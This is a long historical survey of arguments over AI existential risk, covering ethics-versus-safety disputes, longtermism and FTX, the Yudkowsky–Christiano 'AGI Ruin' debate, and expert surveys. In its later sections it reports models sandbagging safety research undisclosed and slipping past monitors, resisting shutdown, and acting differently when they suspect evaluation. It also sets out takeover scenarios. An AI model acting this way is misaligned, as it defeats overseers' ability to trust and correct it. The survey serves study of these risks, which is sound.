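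The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk. That is a fair reply about concern, but money and researchers' time are limited. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the two fields may compete for a fixed amount of attention, or that concern about one may increase the attention given to both. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 70 about ethics and 30 about safety. If the total is fixed, 20 more articles about safety leave 50 about ethics. If concern about safety raises the total to 130, there can be 50 about safety and 80 about ethics.

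Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection on the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned each person to read five headlines with opening lines on one topic (existential risk, present harms or benefits) or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

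Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. Compared with reading nothing, the existential headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
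| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results with an asterisk were statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without reliably making them less worried about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The only result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

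The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one worry pushes another out of a reader's mind, but weak evidence about what Gebru was describing. Nobody in them was allocating a research budget, choosing a career or drafting a law, and a few headlines are much less exposure than years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the safety side, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true".

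There is a little evidence about institutions. Häggström describes a study in which Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially after the warnings of spring 2023. But ChatGPT and its successors could have caused that growth by themselves. The EU's AI Act also suggests that there isn't a fixed pool of attention, since it bans some present uses of AI and includes rules about loss of control. AI ethics might still have gained more if extinction had stayed out of the news.

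### Companies and rich donors

Torres argued that longtermism appeals to the very rich because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty or climate change and lets them feel morally better for concentrating on superintelligence. The main example in the Current Affairs essay is Tallinn, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario.

The dependence on a few donors was real. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had made for potential risks from AI up to December 2021, although not all of it concerned existential risk. Open Philanthropy was funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which had relied on Musk's money early on, later launched a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency.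 In the book-chapter version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the approach matches the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

Funding can determine which questions researchers ask and who is employed to answer them, but it does not show whether their conclusions are true. A donor who made money from software may also prefer a technical solution to AI risk to higher taxes or stricter laws, although several such donors later supported strict laws.

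Gebru's point about the laboratories was stronger than Torres's about the donors' consciences. People who feared AI had founded or funded companies that built more powerful AI, reasoning that somebody would build it anyway and that careful people should lead. A critic could find that worrying even while believing the founders were sincere. Häggström, who rejects most of what Gebru and Torres have written since, conceded in 2024 that the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed safety while racing ahead. The claim that they invented the danger for commercial reasons came mostly after 2022.

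FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, three weeks before Gebru's article. The collapse gave critics a much better example for their argument about donors, because Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest funders and had also put about 500 million dollars into Anthropic. A New Yorker article, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, puts the losses at eight to ten billion dollars or more. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) retells how a lunch with William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, had changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

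After FTX collapsed, the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity for the long-term future, could not pay many of the grants it had promised, so the danger of relying on one fortune had become real. The collapse also gave critics a reason to doubt donors' motives. When Bankman-Fried made dismissive remarks about ethics to a Vox journalist that month, many people took them as proof that the whole movement was a sham. According to Quartz, MacAskill wrote that he would have "much to reflect on" if FTX had misused funds.

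The collapse also drew attention to how Bankman-Fried reasoned about risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would play, and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so playing again always increases it. After ten rounds it has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that the Earth still exists is about 0.1 per cent. This is an odd view for someone who funded work to prevent extinction, and it illustrates why Cremer and Kemp distrusted simple expected-value arguments. The Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Matthews, 2022) blamed "profound philosophical errors" for the collapse.

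The FTX fraud damaged the assumption that donors who talked about humanity's future would be unusually careful with it. The fraud is not evidence about whether misaligned AI is dangerous. Turing, Wiener and Good had made versions of the argument that it is decades before the movement existed.

### The value of people alive now

Torres's central objection was based on a calculation. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill had considered a future containing 10^14 lives. For a future of that size, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth 10^14 × 10^−8 = 10^6 lives. Torres imagined two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this amount. On this view the two are equally good, and with larger estimates of the future population, the second is much better.

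Torres feared that politicians who believed this could sacrifice millions of people for a tiny improvement in the odds for trillions who do not exist. Häggström, an insider whom Torres cited in support, had raised the same danger.

Longtermists replied that Torres had quoted unfairly. Bostrom's sentence about making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" begins "For standard utilitarians", and both essays omit those words. Bostrom did call the collapse of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", but added that perhaps people should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Haydn Belfield of CSER accepted more of the criticism, writing in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that many of the objections to Bostrom were right, but that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, avoided them. This defence works better for Ord than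 for Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote that one can often "simply ignore" an action's effects over the first hundred years, at least to begin with.

The warning about AI does not depend on longtermism. Extinction this century would kill everyone then alive, including many people alive today. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Häggström still believes the longtermist argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because it is a roundabout way of telling people that they and their families might die.

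Longtermism affects how AI compares with other problems. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. Someone who counts only permanent losses will therefore rank AI far above climate change, but climate change can do enormous harm without ending humanity, so it will be much closer to the top for someone who counts deaths and suffering this century.

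Cremer and Kemp found a related problem in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which depends on humanity's "potential". In one of his papers, failing to reach technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, a classification few people would accept. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. Most of the argument about AI would still hold, since nearly everyone would count both extinction and permanent rule by machines as disasters.

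### A narrow and closed community

Cremer and Kemp cited surveys to show how unusual the techno-utopian beliefs were. In one, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. The 760 members who answered a 2007 World Transhumanist Association survey were 90 per cent men and had a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey was of AI safety researchers in particular, and Cremer and Kemp agreed that an unpopular view can be correct. But they thought it undemocratic for such a group to decide for everyone which risks matter and what to do about them.

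The evidence that the community punished critics consists mostly of personal accounts. Torres reported that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work under pressure after Torres published a short critique. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, recalled that after he criticised an idea on Facebook, somebody deleted the post and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism phoned him, all within an hour. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to stop it and others had warned them that they could lose funding. Cremer wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

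Other members said the movement was fond of argument, and some public evidence supports this too. Open Philanthropy published reviews of Carlsmith's report that gave estimates thousands of times lower than his. Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique while working at two of the field's leading institutes. Both sets of accounts can be accurate, since a community may enjoy disputes about probabilities and still react badly to criticism of its leaders or donors. Researchers who depend on a few funders also have reason to be careful, even if no funder threatens them.

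### Common ground and hostility

Some researchers had been trying to bring the two communities together. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the usual division into "near-term" and "long-term" work mixes up four different questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, a study of how today's facial recognition could entrench a dictatorship for a century would fit neither category, because it concerns present technology with extreme long-term effects.

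In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. An ethicist worried about discrimination and a safety researcher worried about loss of control could both want developers to test their models before release. The agreement may break down when their reasons lead them to want different tests, but a regulator can make considerable progress before that happens.

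*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) instead proposes that existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse without escaping human control. For instance, software that spreads false claims about vaccines might weaken the response to an engineered pandemic. The paper is preliminary and does not estimate how large such effects might be.

These proposals had done little to reconcile the two communities by the end of 2022. That November, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson gave a lecture on AI safety at the University of Texas at Austin. He had recently taken leave from the university to work at OpenAI. He said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them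 to the rival Judean liberation groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

Häggström thought the joke exaggerated but partly true. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Safety researchers rarely objected to ethicists' work, though they did object to being told that their own was harmful. Häggström is a safety researcher himself, so he is not a neutral judge. His side also had less to complain about, because it had richer donors.

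On 12 December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander cited ChatGPT as a reason for a truce between the two sides. Users had quickly found ways to make it produce racist insults and drug recipes despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent both. Alexander argued that people who wanted less racist AI now and people who wanted to avoid being killed by AI in twenty years had the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Häggström agreed, but thought twenty years was too long a timeline.

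## 2022: the dispute among alignment researchers over "AGI Ruin"

In 2021 and 2022, the people who feared being killed by AI also argued publicly with one another about how hard alignment was, how much warning people would get, and what anyone could usefully do. Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for two decades, thought humanity was almost certain to fail. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thought a catastrophe was a serious possibility but far from certain.

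### The MIRI conversations and "Death with Dignity"

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing long written discussions between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers. Richard Ngo of OpenAI, one of these researchers, thought that AI might help with alignment research before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lay in the ability to search for plans that work, and that a system without this ability could not help much. In the last discussion, Shah and Yudkowsky returned to this argument, with comments from Ngo, Soares and Tallinn.

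Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about "takeoff", the period when AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has. But people would have a few years when AI was obviously transforming the world and could not yet take it over. Yudkowsky expected much less warning.

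They also disagreed about the past. In a discussion of forecasting with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, Christiano said that Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had been. He asked what neural networks would look like on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. He expected fairly smooth progress in any field where many people were working hard. When the discussion continued, Rob Bensinger objected that whether a far better algorithm exists is a fact about the world, however modest most innovations are. That is true, but the history of innovation is still some evidence of how often people find such algorithms.

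On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds is always worth one bit, whether they go from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:1 to 2:1, so even people who are almost sure to fail have something to work for. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, but the rest of his answer makes it fairly clear that he was serious.

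### One critical try

Two months later Yudkowsky published the full case for his pessimism, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He called its 43 numbered points a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and said he had failed several times to write something better. He assumed readers already accepted the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

Yudkowsky would have settled for a powerful AI that did one decisive job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thought they would not discover what was in that textbook in time.

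Christiano replied on 19 June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He began by agreeing that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that this might look like a sudden coup. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but Covid-19 had made him less confident that it would.

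Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to succeed at the first attempt. People usually solve hard technical problems by failing repeatedly. If each new idea has a one in ten chance of working, a team has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, but only a 10 per cent chance if its first failure is fatal. He expected failure with the first sufficiently capable system to be fatal. In his example, the system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture produces microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

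Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical attempt, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people could learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought they could learn a lot. He worried instead that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He also found the protein story unlikely. He argued that by the time an AI could do all that, other systems would already have either transformed research or killed people "in more boring ways".

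One reason Yudkowsky distrusted experiments on weaker systems was that, at some level of ability, a system may start behaving well in order to deceive its overseers. He argued that if this problem appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, around half of all the problems will first appear after it. Christiano answered that researchers could study deception in advance and, once they had solved it, study the rest. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review from April 2026 by a pseudonymous writer outside the field, mostly sides with Christiano but not on this point. Yudkowsky had already accepted that researchers could deliberately produce such problems early, though he doubted that they would think of all the dangerous ones.

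Researchers can now study some of this behaviour in systems too weak to take over, which supports Christiano. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. Yudkowsky had also warned that people cannot rely on a system's outward behaviour if it has reason to deceive them, and that problem has become more pressing. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, and a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

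### What training puts into a system

Developers have to train a system where its mistakes do little harm, and then rely on what it has learned where its mistakes could do great harm. Yudkowsky thought good behaviour would not carry over, because training rewards what a system does, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour. His main example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did not make them want descendants above all else, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception.

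Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals. He argued that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a bad goal that happens to produce good behaviour in every training example.

Christiano agreed that training a system to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that a system learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. But he considered evolution a weak comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He preferred to compare training to animal breeding. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the present range of human behaviour.

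He also denied that developers would face one enormous leap from safe to dangerous conditions, since they could keep training a system as it gradually became more capable. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* points out that progress has been gradual so far, and that the methods used on GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4. One commenter replied that steady gains in ability could still lead to a sudden increase in danger. If a model has no chance of escaping control until it reaches a certain level of ability, a long series of harmless upgrades is weak evidence that the upgrade that reaches that level will also be harmless.

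Later evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. That December, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

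They also disagreed about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thought it went against the logic of pursuing any goal. He compared instilling it to teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make one exception and answer that 222 + 222 = 555. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for a corrigible agent. Christiano answered that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure was not much evidence.

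Current systems provide some evidence for each side. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that AI agents normally accept new instructions in the middle of a task, which one would not expect if corrigibility were as unnatural as Yudkowsky thought. But in the shutdown experiments of 2025, several models sometimes resisted. Current training therefore seems to produce models that usually accept correction, but not reliably.

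### Looking inside a network and checking its work

Interpretability research aims to read a system's goals directly from its internal calculations, which would be one way around the problem. Yudkowsky doubted that this would save anyone. He wrote that researchers had "no idea" what was going on inside large networks, and that even if they found one planning to kill people, they would still not know how to build a stronger one that had no such plan.

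He also warned against using such tools in training. If a detector catches 90 out of 100 deceptive versions of a system, developers who retrain the system until the detector stops going off may end up with an honest system or with one of the ten deceptive versions it misses.

Christiano agreed that interpretability was hard and that many people were too optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky did not know the field well and was far too confident about it. In September 2022 Yudkowsky set up a prediction market to test part of his view. It asked whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would find inside a language model a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, his own trading pushed the probability down to 25 per cent.

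Yudkowsky argued that people would be unable to check the work of an AI clever enough to save them, because if they could follow every consequence of its plan, it would not be clever enough. Christiano replied that in virtually every field it is much easier to check work than to produce it. He expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it became catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI's alignment plan, published two months later, relied on the same two beliefs.

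AI systems now do some safety research, but people disagree about how useful it is. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed to published work in which AI had found new ways to attack language models and had studied how weak supervisors could train stronger systems. Another replied that this was not the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a more direct problem. Its GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research on capabilities, but about 10 per cent in matched tasks presented as safety research. Its responses did not disclose that the work was worse. OpenAI's staff noticed, but its automated monitors mostly missed it. Christiano may still be right that checking is easier than producing, but the developers' checks were not good enough here.

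### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky thought one aligned system would not be enough, because somebody else would soon build a dangerous one. He guessed that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too. The first developer would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop all the others.

His example was to burn all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this. He considered every pivotal act he knew of too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss, so he had chosen one that showed roughly how much power would be necessary. He thought any AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

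Christiano considered the idea of a single decisive act misguided. He thought that aligned systems could reduce the danger without one, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up resources that a misaligned system might otherwise exploit. He also pointed out that a company able to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He admitted that strict limits on AI through ordinary politics would be historically unusual, but gave them much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

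Yudkowsky later put more weight on politics. In 2025 he and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that called for an international ban. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* cites the book as evidence against his earlier claim that people cannot "just" decide not to build AGI. This is a little unfair, as a commenter there pointed out. He had written in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide, and the book proposed roughly such a stop.

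### The DeepMind poll

In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team recorded how far they agreed with each of the 43 points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports their answers without names. It places nine points among those with most agreement, four among those with most disagreement, and sixteen among the most divisive. They include:

| Result | Yudkowsky's claims |
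|---|---|
| Most agreement | AI will not stop at human ability; a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training towards a goal does not instil that goal; corrigibility goes against goal-directed reasoning |
| Most disagreement | A pivotal act is necessary; people cannot learn to notice the dangers for themselves; a world that survives would already have a plan |
| Most division | People cannot cooperate to avoid building AGI; limited AI is not enough; abilities carry over further than alignment; people cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world; AI thinks in alien concepts |

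The eight mostly accepted Yudkowsky's account of why the problem was dangerous, but many of them rejected his account of what it would take to survive. One wrote that the idea of a tiny group saving the world was close to the opposite of the truth, because a tiny group would want to build extremely dangerous AI and most of the world would support stopping them.

The scores are hard to interpret. The team admitted that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it mattered, and thought it should have asked for two scores instead of one that mixed agreement with importance. For example, several members mostly agreed that discovering a murderous plan inside one system would not show anyone how to build a safe one, but one of them added that the discovery would still "massively" change the situation.

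The poll was also small. Its eight respondents spoke only for themselves, and some rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. Still, it is good evidence that people at a leading laboratory could think a misaligned superintelligence would easily take over and yet keep working there.

### Grace's counterarguments

In October 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which looked for gaps in a three-step version of the argument. The steps were that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that the future will therefore probably be bad. Carlsmith had earlier divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each.

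She disputed the first step, arguing that companies would want systems that pursue goals to some extent, but that this might fall well short of the single-minded planning the argument requires. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into building agents that carry out long tasks. This goes some way towards what she described, but whether it will lead to the dangerous kind of planning is still unclear.

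On the second, she doubted that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Any written rules for drawing a human face would leave out something important, but image generators had learned from examples to produce convincing faces. This is good evidence that machines can learn complicated things about people, but it is less reassuring about a system that searches for the most extreme way to satisfy its goals, because an image generator only has to produce a typical face.

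She objected to the third step because people dominate other animals by sharing knowledge and cooperating, as well as through individual cleverness. A cleverer machine would therefore not automatically defeat a whole society that had useful machines of its own. Finally, she thought the argument might also imply that corporations would destroy humanity, which they have not done. They are more capable than any one person and pursue goals that differ from most people's. The comparison is limited because corporations need people to do their work and would not survive without them.

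Grace still thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

### Complaints about tone and confidence

Christiano, too, objected to Yudkowsky's confidence almost as much as to his conclusions. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but asserted far more than they supported. Yudkowsky had also written that nobody else had been able to write such a list, and he took this as a sign that humanity was losing. Christiano answered that a report by ARC had already described at least ten difficulties of the same kind, and that other researchers had not seen writing such a list as a priority.

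Some commenters on Christiano's reply agreed with him. One, who had debated Yudkowsky, wrote that Yudkowsky would not have found his ideas so hard to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Another had privately made a similar list of disagreements after reading *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and said that people who thought they had solutions should talk. Other readers thought people had kept quiet partly because Yudkowsky's manner gave the impression that nobody else could think about the subject.

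The argument took place mostly on a few internet forums, but it also reached people outside the field. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that many young people outside the San Francisco area first saw all the arguments for doom in one place in 2022. Scott Aaronson responded in November by dividing people worried about AI into "Orthodox" and "Reform". He put Yudkowsky in the first group and himself in the second, which worried more about people misusing AI and expected to make progress by experimenting on real systems.

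On 11 December, after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano debated many of the same questions with Gabriel Alfour of the start-up Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic because he saw companies racing each other, thought alignment was hard in ways that people deal with badly, and believed there was little time left.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky rarely made predictions anyone could check. He knew of only two that bore on how science works, and he thought both had been wrong. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that advanced AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. But the MIRI conversations had produced one clear disagreement about the near future, over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very difficult problems.

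Christiano recorded the terms of the bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent for the gold and no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano had at first thought a gold was well over five years away, but he gave it a higher chance after looking at old problems.

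Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16 ÷ 8). If none did, that person should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 ÷ 84). Christiano soon decided this adjustment was too strong, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

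In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems for them, and the systems took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later the company's new system read the problems in ordinary language, solved five of the six within the normal time limit, and scored 35 points. Olympiad officials graded the answers.

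OpenAI announced the same score, graded by three former medallists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that 35 was exactly the threshold for a gold medal and that prediction markets had given such a result a low probability.

On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained beforehand what would make him concede. The system had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limit and earn the medal without partial credit. Google's result met these conditions. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance did not happen.

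Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medals revealed little, because all five solved problems were easier than one a DeepMind system had solved in 2024. This was reasonable caution about a single contest, but AI systems have since gone far beyond olympiad problems, so the slow progress on hard problems that Christiano expected did not last long. He had already said in 2025 that progress in mathematics since the bet was near the top tenth of what he had thought possible.

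The bet was a poor test of the larger disagreement, as Christiano had pointed out when they made it, because it mostly tested his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. He had still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a very fast takeoff, perhaps from 30 to 50 per cent. In 2026 a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 per cent.

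Despite the lost bet, the review concludes that Christiano's predictions have held up better than Yudkowsky's over four years of progress. Christiano expected companies to train AI on many short tasks and combine the resulting skills in larger projects alongside people, which is roughly what they did. Some commenters thought the two men's records were closer than the review suggests.

The review also complains that Yudkowsky's claims depend on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which make it hard to tell when a claim has failed. According to the review, Yudkowsky usually answers that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This is possible in principle, but people trust such forecasts because they have watched many rockets land. Nobody has yet built an AI system that could overpower humanity, so there are no past cases to check his forecast against.

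## 2022: what machine-learning researchers said when asked

Yudkowsky, Christiano and the people who argued with them were a tiny part of the field. Most machine-learning researchers had never published anything about existential risk, and their silence could have meant contempt, agreement or lack of time. In 2022, researchers ran three separate studies to find out what this majority thought.

### The AI Impacts survey

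AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a survey that Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran from 12 June to 3 August. To reach people who publish on machine learning, whatever their opinions, they selected a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. They wrote to about 4,271 people and got 738 replies, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17 per cent. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, adds that the invitation did not mention risk and that people in the final round were usually offered 50 dollars.

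The questionnaire that AI Impacts sent out begins with dates and the speed of progress. The third of its seven parts asks people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then had to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
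|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few very worried people hardly affect it, but they can raise the mean a great deal. If five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 0, 5, 15 and 50 per cent, their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 14 per cent, the same as in the real survey.

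### One set of answers, many headlines

All of these statements about the 2022 answers are accurate:

- The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance.
- Nearly half (48 per cent) gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.
- A quarter gave it no chance at all.
- Nine per cent gave it at least an even chance, up from 3 per cent in 2016.
- On average, researchers gave good outcomes 50 per cent and bad ones 31 per cent.
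- Fifty-nine per cent thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

An editor could use this list to write a frightening or a reassuring story without printing anything false. The last item received much less attention than the first two, although it came from the same questionnaire.

The 5 per cent figure is the median probability that respondents gave for a catastrophe, not the share of respondents who expect one. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in reporting the result, and Grace warned against it in March 2023. If everyone in the survey had answered exactly 5 per cent, the median would be the same, but nobody would think a catastrophe likely.

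The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is also vague. A respondent could have included a worldwide dictatorship or a century of mass unemployment. AI Impacts therefore asked some people one of two more precise questions. Those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Those asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome gave a median answer of 10 per cent.

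This is the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. AI Impacts offered two explanations, chance and people's tendency to find a story more probable when it includes a plausible cause. In a well-known example from psychology, people think a flood in California caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood somewhere in North America.

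The groups were also small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 149 people answered the broad question in 2022 and 162 answered the narrow one. With groups of this size, chance alone can easily move a percentage by eight points.

A third explanation is that people answer in round numbers. Few write 7 per cent, so the median goes straight from 5 to 10 once half the group gives 10 or more. When Grace and colleagues repeated both questions in 2023 with much larger groups, the medians were again 5 per cent on the broad question and 10 per cent on the narrow one, although the shares answering at least 10 per cent differed by only four points, at 47 and 51 per cent.

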